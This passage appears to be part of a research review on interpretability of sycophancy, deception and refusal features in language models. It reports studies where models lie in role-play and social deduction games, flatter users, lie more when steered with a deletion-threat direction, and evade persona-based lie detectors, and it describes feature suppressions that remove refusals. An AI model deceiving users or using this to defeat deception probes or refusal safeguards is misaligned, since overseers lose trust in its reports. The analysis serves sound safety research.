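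The study did test attention heads jointly. Removing two heads in layer 22 together disturbed the warm mode 1.74 times as much as the sum of their separate effects, and the paper calls this pair synergistic. For another pair, which it calls redundant, the ratio was 0.24. These labels seem to be reversed, because joint damage greater than the sum is the sign of redundancy that Gong and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In the second pair, removing both heads did less damage than removing the more important one alone, so they may partly counteract each other.

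### Steering agreement and praise separately

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, divided sycophancy by what the model does instead of by motive. They looked at sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (telling the user they are brilliant). The prompts included users' claims about simple arithmetic and facts, such as the false claim that 18 − 12 = 5. The researchers varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, because a model that doesn't know the answer may agree out of ignorance.

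They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The model seems to represent agreement in general first, and whether the claim is true only in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in all layers.

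They then steered with each direction in three models. Each cell below shows the change in the steered behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
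| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The averages include layers where steering did very little, so the effects at the best layers are larger.

The evidence for separating praise from agreement is good, but the evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement is weaker than the table suggests because of how the models behaved before steering. Qwen3-30B already agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones, so steering towards sycophantic agreement could hardly raise genuine agreement. The researchers steered genuine agreement downwards, which could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreeing with anything would have produced much the same results.

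A test on harder questions partly avoids this problem. On a set of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its replies before steering, so the rate had room to rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement moved its target 4.5 times as much as it moved the other behaviours, and steering genuine agreement moved its target 2.9 times as much. On a benchmark of longer conversations, where users keep pressing a false belief, the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 of a turn earlier on average, compared with only 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. Together with the geometry, these results make a reasonable case that the two kinds of agreement are at least partly separate. However, they show cross-effects rather than interactions, because Vennemeyer and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time.

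### One direction with unequal effects

A direction built in the more usual way is less selective. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 25 topics, each in two versions where the user took opposite sides. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just going along with the user. With only one version, this is hard to tell from a stable opinion. For instance, the model usually agreed that books are better than movies, but usually disagreed with the reverse.

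Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Six others had a clear factual answer, such as whether the Earth is round. Buchan subtracted the mean activation when the model agreed from the mean when it disagreed, and added the resulting direction at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 88.9% from an average of 93.2%, while agreement with correct facts fell by 14.3% from an average of 95.7%. The difference between these drops was 74.6 points, compared with 7.3 for a random direction tried on some of the items.

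The same push along the direction had very different effects on two groups of prompts, even though the groups started from similar rates of agreement. Buchan found that the direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for both groups, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97, so greater overlap with the activations behind sycophantic agreement is unlikely to explain the difference.

This could be an interaction, in which something about factual questions protects the answer in later layers. Buchan favours a similar explanation, in which the disturbance spreads differently as the model generates text. But the measurement scale could also be responsible. The model agreed with some of the facts in all 20 samples, which doesn't show how close it is to changing its answer. It may be much further from denying that the Earth is round than from changing its answer about cats, in which case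 the same reduction in log-odds would flip only the answer about cats. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" would help to settle this.

Buchan also varied the prompt to test more directly whether the background matters. The main experiment told the model to answer like a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt and no steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5%. With the neutral prompt, steering at half the original strength lowered agreement with correct facts by 30 points, from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3 points under the casual prompt. On these figures, the interaction between steering and prompt is about −27 percentage points. This estimate is uncertain, because in a separate run with the casual prompt and the same strength, factual agreement was 78%, 18 points below the usual 96%.

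The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they built their directions from different contrasts. Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement, which doesn't separate deferring to a user from knowing that the user is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted genuine agreement as a negative example when they built their sycophantic-agreement direction. A developer who uses Buchan's contrast may well get a model that flatters less but is also less willing to confirm that vaccines don't cause autism. A test with only false claims would miss the second change. Buchan studied mainly one model, and the same method reduced sycophantic agreement in Mistral-7B only from 96% to 85%.

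### What people's ratings and warmth training add

One reason agreeableness seems a natural ingredient of sycophancy is that people who see one in a chatbot tend to see the other. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked participants to read conversations with a chatbot and rate it. Their final scale has eight items in three groups, which are uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In a study of 291 people, ratings of sycophancy and agreeableness correlated at r = .47. In the next study, with 295 people and new conversations, the correlation was only .26. The correlation between obsequiousness and agreeableness fell from .29 to .04. Extraversion, which ranked first in the cosine similarities, correlated with sycophancy at .27 in the first study and .16 in the second.

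These correlations are weak evidence about what happens inside a model. The researchers had instructed the chatbots either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user, so the instructions linked the two ratings. The same person also gave both ratings, and their general impression of the chatbot could have influenced each. The scale does show that people experience agreement and flattery as related (the two groups of items correlated at .61 and .49), but the model could still have separate features for them.

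Training experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on these conversations and tested them on factual and medical questions. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Much of the damage is therefore a general loss of accuracy, and the additional 4 points or so are specific to sycophancy. The gap between the warm and original models was also larger when users expressed sadness (11.9 points) than when they gave no personal context (6.8 points).

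Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

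This is the best evidence that something like agreeableness can cause sycophancy. It doesn't identify which feature is responsible, because fine-tuning changes many features at once and warm text is also lively, personal and emotional. Extraversion could explain the result nearly as well. It also doesn't show that warmth contributes to sycophancy in models that weren't trained to be warm.

### Varying agreeableness and sycophancy together

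Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, ran the closest thing to a joint experiment. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and prompted 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters to adopt them. In character, each model filled in a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire and then responded to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and looks for agreement.

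More agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of the models, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model's average sycophancy score was 0.05 with a persona and 0.36 without one, and 99% of the personas made it clearly less sycophantic than it was by default. Even an agreeable persona would therefore usually have reduced its sycophancy. The personas also differed in occupation, background and way of speaking, so something other than agreeableness may have produced the correlation.

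Shah and colleagues measure sycophancy as an outcome and do not set it independently. We found no experiment that steers an agreeableness feature and a sycophancy feature both separately and together, so we don't know whether agreeableness adds to sycophancy or controls whether it appears. The answer may differ between models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model Shah and colleagues tested, more agreeable personas were less sycophantic (correlation −0.48).

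## Does a deception feature mean the same thing when the model is playing a role?

A model playing a secret agent may say that some documents are safe when they are not, and a model hiding its own mistake from a user may produce almost the same sentence. A feature that is active in both cases might track an attempt to mislead, or only the presence of deceit in the text, and steering it could affect the two cases differently. To test this, researchers first have to decide which cases count as deception, and they disagree about whether role-play does.

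### When does a false statement count as deception?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A poker player who bluffs to make an opponent believe something false is deceiving strategically, unlike a stick insect, which misleads predators without trying to.

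They argue that role-play is an unclear case. Actors and novelists knowingly say false things, but they expect their audience to know they are presenting fiction. Similarly, a model that writes a liar's lines may not be trying to fool the user, in which case there would be no deceptive intent for a detector to find.

Their main example comes from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility after an incident nobody else knows about, and the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would label dishonest. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the president's gaze, as a short story would.

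To test whether models see such prompts as artificial, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether each prompt was likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than a control set from real applications. Since that question could itself suggest that the prompts were artificial, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's likely writer. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. The model can therefore recognise the scenarios as artificial when asked, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether it does so while playing the role.

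Smith and colleagues also tried to end the role-play by telling Gemini, after a MASK prompt, that it could stop and asking it to describe itself. It nearly always dropped the role. But when the prompt had said that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to say anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They suggest that the original prompt changed what the model believed about itself, which would make its false answer an honest mistake.

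Some researchers define lying without considering intent. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and judges belief by what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Belief is easier to measure than intent, but role-play remains a problem, because a model that knows it is playing a character could count as asserting something false even when the character is telling the truth.

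### Two steering studies of the same model

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered SAE features in Llama 3.3 70B whose labels mentioned deception or role-play. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four randomly chosen features together. They gave the model a self-referential prompt, which told it to focus on its own focusing and keep doing so, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of the 50 trials with them amplified.

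If these claims were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have made them more common. Berg and colleagues argue that, taken at face value, the result suggests the model's denials are the role-play, though they don't claim that the model is conscious. They also steered the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified.

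They repeated the consciousness test after three other prompts:

| What came before the question | Claims with features suppressed | Claims with features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Writing a history of Rome | 0% | 0% |
| Generating ideas about consciousness | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

The zeros show that suppressing the features doesn't make the model say yes to everything. They also give a large interaction between steering and the prompt, (96 − 16) − (0 − 0) = 80 percentage points. Berg and colleagues describe the features as gating the claims, but the numbers are equally consistent with the prompt gating the features' effect.

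The interaction is less certain when measured in log-odds. Going from 16% to 96% is a rise of about 4.8. If the model claimed to be conscious once in 10,000 replies after a control prompt, the same rise would bring the rate to only about 1%, which probably wouldn't show up in 20 trials per condition.

Two other controls are weak or missing. Berg and colleagues report no comparison with random features steered at the same strength. On TruthfulQA, they compare suppression with amplification, so the 24-point gap could come mostly from amplification damaging the model's answers. A wrong answer on that test may also be a mistake rather than a lie, but the AI judge had to label each answer truthful or deceptive.

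The labels may also be misleading. One of the features is labelled as maintaining a role by concealing an artificial nature. Text that activates it may often discuss being artificial, so amplifying it could make the model talk about being artificial without making it less honest. Some of the amplified replies fit this explanation, such as one in which the model called itself a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness.

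In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from the same supplier, Goodfire, but could not stop it lying. They adapted a social deduction game in which the model secretly leads the smaller of two factions and wins if the others elect it president. Just before the vote, two players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

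In the steering tests, the factions were snails and slugs, to avoid political associations. DeLeeuw and colleagues manually adjusted more than 100 features whose labels related to deception, lying, identity and similar topics. Whether they turned these features all the way down or all the way up, the model playing the slug leader still claimed to be a snail or produced broken text. Suppressing a feature for bananas, by contrast, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

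These were small, exploratory tests. The prompt also begins with an order to play ruthlessly to win, so a lie in this game is close to following instructions. Llama 3.3 70B was in a group of models that lied in 90 to 100% of games without steering, so amplification could barely increase the rate.

### Groups, labels or context?

The studies measured different outcomes, so both results could be right. It is unclear why features that had such a large effect on one kind of statement had so little on another.

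The difference in results can't be explained entirely by the fact that Berg and colleagues steered groups of features while DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly steered single ones. Berg and colleagues also varied six features one at a time, and each produced the same pattern as the groups. Suppressing one of the six, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", raised claims of consciousness. DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed a feature with the same label, and this did not stop the lying.

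Grouping features could still matter within the game if several of them are redundant. An appendix note in *The Secret Agenda* reports that, in tests with a Gemma model, suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying but severely damaged the model's coherence. This is poor evidence of redundancy, because the loss of coherence could by itself explain why the lying stopped.

Bad labels are a more likely cause, and DeLeeuw and colleagues favour this explanation. Most of the deception-labelled features they examined in Gemma were inactive while the model lied, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

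If labels are the problem, directions built from the behaviour itself should work better. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, tried this with QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave the model a job and a secret misdeed, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and had a user ask a question that might expose the secret. They built a direction from the difference between the model's activations when it was told to be honest and when it was told it could choose to lie. An AI judge gave the replies an average liar score of 0.70 without steering, 0.59 with steering towards honesty and 0.83 with steering away from it. Simply telling the model to be honest lowered the score more than steering did, to 0.53.

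Steering can therefore change, at least modestly, how much a model lies when playing a role. It is hard to attribute this effect to the choice of steering direction alone, because Wang and colleagues also used a different model and scenario.

In a second experiment, they asked factual questions and reminded the model that it could lie or be honest. It never lied without steering, but it lied in 40% of cases when they added a direction built from threats to delete the model for telling the truth. In one example, the steered model lies after the conclusion in its written reasoning is that the user must want a lie. This looks more like playing along than deceiving. A direction may produce lies by changing how the model interprets its instructions.

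In a game where everyone expects bluffing, a model's false claim about its faction may have little in common with a lie to a real user. Researchers could test this by suppressing the same features in the game and in a setting where the model has its own reason to lie, then measuring how much it lies in each.

### Directions built from deceptive and honest roles

Role-play can also be a way to find a deception direction. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a model answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. They averaged the activations over each character's replies to get one vector per role, and subtracted:

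d = mean(deceptive role vectors) − mean(honest role vectors)

A new reply's lie score is the dot product of d with the reply's average activation. Building d, the *persona direction*, requires no labelled lies. The method is based on the idea that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, so lying in any setting may resemble playing a liar. In two small Llama models, the direction separated lies from honest answers to a useful degree on datasets not used to build it.

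Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried the method on larger models. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The direction built from the original roles did badly on a Liars' Bench dataset in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. It scored 0.593 at the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.148 at an earlier layer, where it usually ranked honest answers above lies. The original deceptive characters control what they disclose, but none of them pretends to be ignorant. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten roles: four who know something and deny it, three who really don't know, and three who know and say so. With these roles included, the direction scored 0.912 on this dataset. It averaged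 0.899 over five datasets, while a supervised probe at the same layer averaged 0.778.

### Identically worded denials

The extended direction's high score on this dataset has a simpler explanation than lie detection. Nearly all the lies denied knowledge, while most of the honest answers did not. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking inside the model, scores 0.916.

To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials, on which the extended direction's score fell to 0.721. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the top 2.5% scored 0.733 or higher, so a score of 0.721 could be due to chance.

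A direction built from only the ten new roles showed the problem more clearly. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies in the full dataset, but also 95% of the honest denials. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. This suggests that, on this dataset, the persona directions mainly detected the wording of a denial.

On the other datasets, the extended direction may detect something broader than deception. A direction built by contrasting sycophantic roles with blunt ones, none of them deceptive, transferred slightly better to those datasets (0.936 against 0.917). Al Zami and colleagues also built directions by randomly splitting 35 unrelated roles into two groups. The extended direction outperformed these, so the choice of roles matters. However, its improvement over the original deception direction was no larger than adding random roles can produce.

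### Detecting what the model knows

When a model falsely denies knowing something, it knows the answer, whereas in a true denial it doesn't. To capture this difference, Al Zami and colleagues used 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about private, unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted the same scripted denial as the model's reply, so the wording of the reply could not affect the result. They then subtracted the mean for the unanswerable questions from the mean for the answerable ones to get a *knowledge direction*.

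On the identically worded denials from Llama, the direction scored 0.793, with a 95% interval from 0.728 to 0.852. This is above the range for random directions and consistent with the direction tracking the model's knowledge. It isn't proof, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and the direction could be detecting some other difference between those questions. An ordinary supervised probe scored about the same, at 0.779.

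Al Zami and colleagues then added the two scores, after dividing each by its spread on ordinary answers. It was reasonable to expect this to work because a lie about knowledge involves both denying knowledge of the answer and having it, while an honest denial or an honest claim to know involves only one of these. If each direction detected one part, lies would get the highest total.

In practice, the sum averaged 0.906 over the five Llama datasets, too close to the persona direction's 0.899 to count as an improvement. On the identically worded denials, it scored 0.787, which was better than the persona direction but not the knowledge direction. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the sum caught 38% of the lies, compared with 47% for the persona direction alone.

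Even a successful sum would not show that the two features add up inside the model. The researchers combined two measurements after the model had written its reply, and neither shows how the model produced that reply.

### Failures on other models

The table gives AUROC for denials with the same wording. For Gemma, only the opening sentence was the same, and there were just 34 lies.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of range for random directions |
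|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

In Mistral, a persona direction separated lies from honest denials with the same words, so the diagnosis from Llama doesn't hold for every model. The knowledge direction worked well in Mistral, barely in Qwen and not in Gemma. On a separate set of Gemma's lies, it scored 0.236, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies. It also failed on a version of Mistral trained to conceal the user's gender (0.440), though it had narrowly passed the same test on Llama.

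The extended persona direction failed on Qwen, where it averaged 0.441. Al Zami and colleagues suspected that Qwen was bad at role-play, since an AI judge found only 28% of its replies fully in character, compared with 69% for Llama. They rewrote the prompts and raised Qwen's figure to 69%, but the direction still transferred worse than an ordinary probe, and they have no explanation for this.

Al Zami and colleagues also steered Llama with the extended persona direction in 27 role-play scenarios where the model had an unfavourable fact to hide. The average disclosure score, where 1 means that the model revealed the fact, fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Two random directions had no such effect. The direction therefore influences concealment in role-play, but the replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, and that style may explain the drop in disclosure. The researchers collected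 only one answer per scenario and used a single AI labeller.

### Testing deception features in groups

None of these studies measured how several deception features work together. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) comes closer, using transcoder features from Qwen3-4B. The researchers gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and had a user ask for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if the model withheld the word. This is hardly deception by Smith and colleagues' definition, since the model is following an instruction and may not be giving the user any false belief.

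Lim and colleagues traced attribution graphs for these prompts and collected 112 features related to secrecy, hiding and negation, each of which had changed the outcome for at least one prompt when steered. They took the ten that occurred most often and subtracted five times each feature's activity, which drives it well below zero. The model then revealed the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Adding five times the activity made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it. But the same change also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had previously withheld it, so increasing these features' activity doesn't simply make the model more secretive.

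The ten features outperformed 100 random groups of ten, but Lim and colleagues drew those groups from the same list of secrecy features. The comparison shows that the frequent features have a larger effect than the rarer ones. It doesn't show how much of the effect would come from steering any ten features that strongly. The list also includes one feature three times under different labels, so it has fewer than 112 distinct features.

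In the attribution graphs, two of the ten features, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed six features in the group. Lim and colleagues steered this pair and compared it with the 28 possible pairs of the other eight. Steering the pair downwards made the model reveal 100% of the withheld words, compared with an average of 45.8% for the other pairs. Steering it upwards made the model withhold words in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs.

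They present this as an example of how circuit analysis can reveal interactions, but a simpler explanation may be that one or both features have a strong effect alone. They don't report the effect of steering each feature separately, and nobody can calculate an interaction without those two figures. Even with them, the downward result would be hard to interpret, because the pair already reached the ceiling of 100%.

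### Context, interaction or a wrong label?

There is good evidence that deception features depend on context. The most direct evidence comes from the results after different prompts in Llama, but without a random-feature control, it is unclear whether the effect is specific to deception.

The evidence for an interaction between deception and role-play features is much weaker. A proper test would steer one feature of each kind, separately and together, in a situation where the model has a reason to lie. Berg and colleagues had features of both kinds, but they drew their groups of features from a single pool, so their results can't separate the two. In addition, suppressing any one of the six features they tested individually raised the rate of consciousness claims to nearly 100%, which left little room to see a larger joint effect.

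Wrong labels probably explain some of the apparent dependence on context. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" really tracks denials of knowledge. It will be active when a model lies by claiming ignorance and inactive when it lies by inventing a story. If the model lies the first way in one role and the second way in another, a researcher who trusts the label may conclude that the role determines whether the feature is active, when in fact the feature responds to denials in both roles. Comparing lies with honest statements in the same words, as Al Zami and colleagues did, can expose this error before a larger experiment on interactions.

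## Which features trigger refusal, and which suppress it?

A model may refuse because it lacks the information or because the request is harmful, and the two kinds of refusal depend partly on different features. Joad and colleagues found that ablating the safety direction left many other refusals in place. In the clearest published case of suppression, which concerns missing information, one group of features makes the model decline to answer, and another group weakens the first when the model recognises the subject.

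### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers and used attribution graphs to trace which features contributed to a chosen output word. They then grouped features with similar meanings and tested the graphs by steering these groups in Haiku itself.

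A model trained only to continue text will guess when it doesn't know something. When Haiku had to complete a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays, with no chat formatting, it chose pickleball. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

The graph for the first word of the apology has two competing pathways. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, while "can't answer" features push it more strongly to apologise. The "can't answer" features are typically active when an assistant questions the premise of a question or lacks the information to reply. They get input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, so they are on by default. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which the name activates.

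When the question is about Michael Jordan, the name activates features specific to him. These activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when the assistant can probably answer the question. The Jordan features and the known-answer features both lower the activity of the "can't answer" features, so the sport pathway determines the output and the model answers "Basketball".

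*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the activity of each group as a percentage of its level in whichever of the two prompts activated it more:

| | Batkin question | Jordan question |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 28% | 100% |
| Unknown name | 100% | 10% or less |
| Can't answer | 100% | 10% or less |
| Most likely first word | "I", starting a refusal (99.7%) | "Basketball" (99.9%) |

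In this account, the model doesn't need to detect that it lacks an answer. It declines unless something indicates that it has one.

### Which interventions worked

Lindsey and colleagues changed one group at a time and recorded the model's next word. The strengths below are multiples of the group's normal activity, and a negative number means its activity was pushed below zero.

| Question | Group changed | Strength | Result |
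|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | Refusal falls to 9%, "Chess" rises to 51% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | Refusal falls to about 1%, "Chess" rises to 88% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | "Chess" becomes the most likely answer, at 39% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | Refusal rises to 54%, "Basketball" falls to 34% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
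| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | No refusal, "Basketball" stays at 99% |

The first row is good evidence of suppression because the researchers measured the groups' activity as well as the output. Raising the known-answer group's activity reduced that of both other groups to about a third of its original level or less.

In the last row, amplifying the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline, although it should have if those features feed the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" group stayed at 8%, and stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. Yet suppressing the same "unknown name" features on the Batkin question removed the refusal almost completely.

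One explanation is gating. On the Jordan question, the known-answer features may hold the "can't answer" features so far below their threshold that extra input from "unknown name" makes no difference, as in the rectifier example. But the two questions differ in other ways too, and the graph may omit part of the mechanism. Researchers could test for gating by amplifying "unknown name" and suppressing "known answer" on the Jordan question, first separately and then together. The study reports only changes to one group at a time, so its results can't be used to calculate the size of any interaction.

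The strengths are also a concern because normal text would not push these features to 20 times their usual activity, and a group pushed that far may affect parts of the model that it normally doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths were high and conclude that they had identified only part of the mechanism. Still, most of the changes had the predicted effect, and the model usually answered with sensible words.

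### A familiar name without the facts

The same mechanism may explain some false answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

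None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active for Batson, but several were weakly active for Karpathy. The proposed explanation is that these features respond to a familiar name, whether or not the model knows the requested fact. They reduce the activity of the "can't answer" features, and once the model has started to answer, it produces the most plausible title it can.

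Steering experiments support this account. When the researchers amplified the known-answer features fivefold on the Batson question, the model said that Batson had written several papers but would not name one. When they amplified the features fifteenfold, it invented a book called "The Batson Principle". When they suppressed the features at a strength of −10 on the Karpathy question, the model apologised and declined to name a paper.

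That last result shows that the known-answer features can affect whether the model answers about Karpathy. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original error, because a strength of −10 does much more than remove their small contribution. Setting them to zero would test this more directly.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the known-answer group was more active on the Batkin question, which the model declined to answer (28%), than on the Karpathy question, which it answered (no more than 16%). If these figures use the same scale and the same features, something else must have helped to turn off the refusal on the Karpathy question. Features specific to Karpathy might have suppressed the "can't answer" features directly, as the Jordan features do.

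### Earlier evidence from open models

Lindsey and colleagues built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features for known and unknown entities in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando's team asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

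For each SAE feature, they calculated

separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

and reversed the subtraction to find features for known entities. They picked the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that a feature specific to basketball players, say, would not qualify. The best unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model was active on "Michael Joordan", with the extra "o", and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

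Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of this model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, but amplifying the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. They compared these results with the effects of steering ten random features. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The steering was again strong, adding a vector about twice the size of the whole activation vector.

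In one example, amplifying the unknown-entity feature made the small Gemma model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't get a similar result for Michael Jordan. The two experiments used different models and features, but the mechanism may also help explain the difference. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature reduces later heads' attention to the name. These heads normally retrieve facts about the named entity, so the model may decline partly because it doesn't retrieve them. The attribution graphs for Haiku hold attention fixed, so they would not show such a mechanism.

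The SAEs were trained on the version of Gemma without chat training, so the features probably existed before the model learned to decline. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. Haiku guessed a sport for Batkin when there was no chat formatting, which fits this explanation.

### From particular harms to a general refusal

The features behind refusals of harmful requests seem to form a hierarchy. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, feed more general "harmful request" features, which feed refusal features in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues studied this by estimating the connections between features across many prompts and tracing graphs for 200 varied harmful requests.

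The features for specific kinds of harm are mostly active in ordinary documents, while the general ones are mostly active when a user asks an assistant for something inappropriate. The researchers found very few refusal features when they trained transcoders only on ordinary documents. They suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm from its initial training text, and that later training connects these to a general feature that triggers refusal.

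Many different dangers lead to the same few features, so intervening on those features affects the response to all of them. This would help to explain why a single refusal direction works as well as it does. But several dozen features were consistently influential, in several loose groups. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than one linear classifier, which is consistent with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

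Sometimes only the combination of two features is dangerous. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. If we score a refusal as 1 and an advertisement as 0, and assume that the model would also advertise a product with neither chemical, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a perfect conjunction.

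However, this interaction is between two parts of a prompt, and it doesn't mean that the refusal features themselves interact. The model may combine the two chemicals at an early step and retrieve the fact that the mixture is toxic. The mixture's danger could then activate the "harmful request" features as any other danger would.

Refusals that look alike can also have different causes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compares two requests about the same dangerous subject. For the first, features for a harmful act involving that subject fed the "harmful request" features. For the second, the graph contained no features for the act, and most of the input to the "harmful request" features came from activity that the transcoder didn't capture. This suggested that the act made no difference to the second refusal. When the researchers replaced the act with a harmless one, the model still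 refused, wrongly describing the question as a request to create something dangerous.

They traced this false description to two groups of features, one for the subject and one for refusing. Suppressing either group at a strength of −10 almost entirely turned off the features behind the false description. This could be a conjunction, where both groups must be active, or a causal chain, where one group activates the other, since suppressing either group would have the same effect in both cases.

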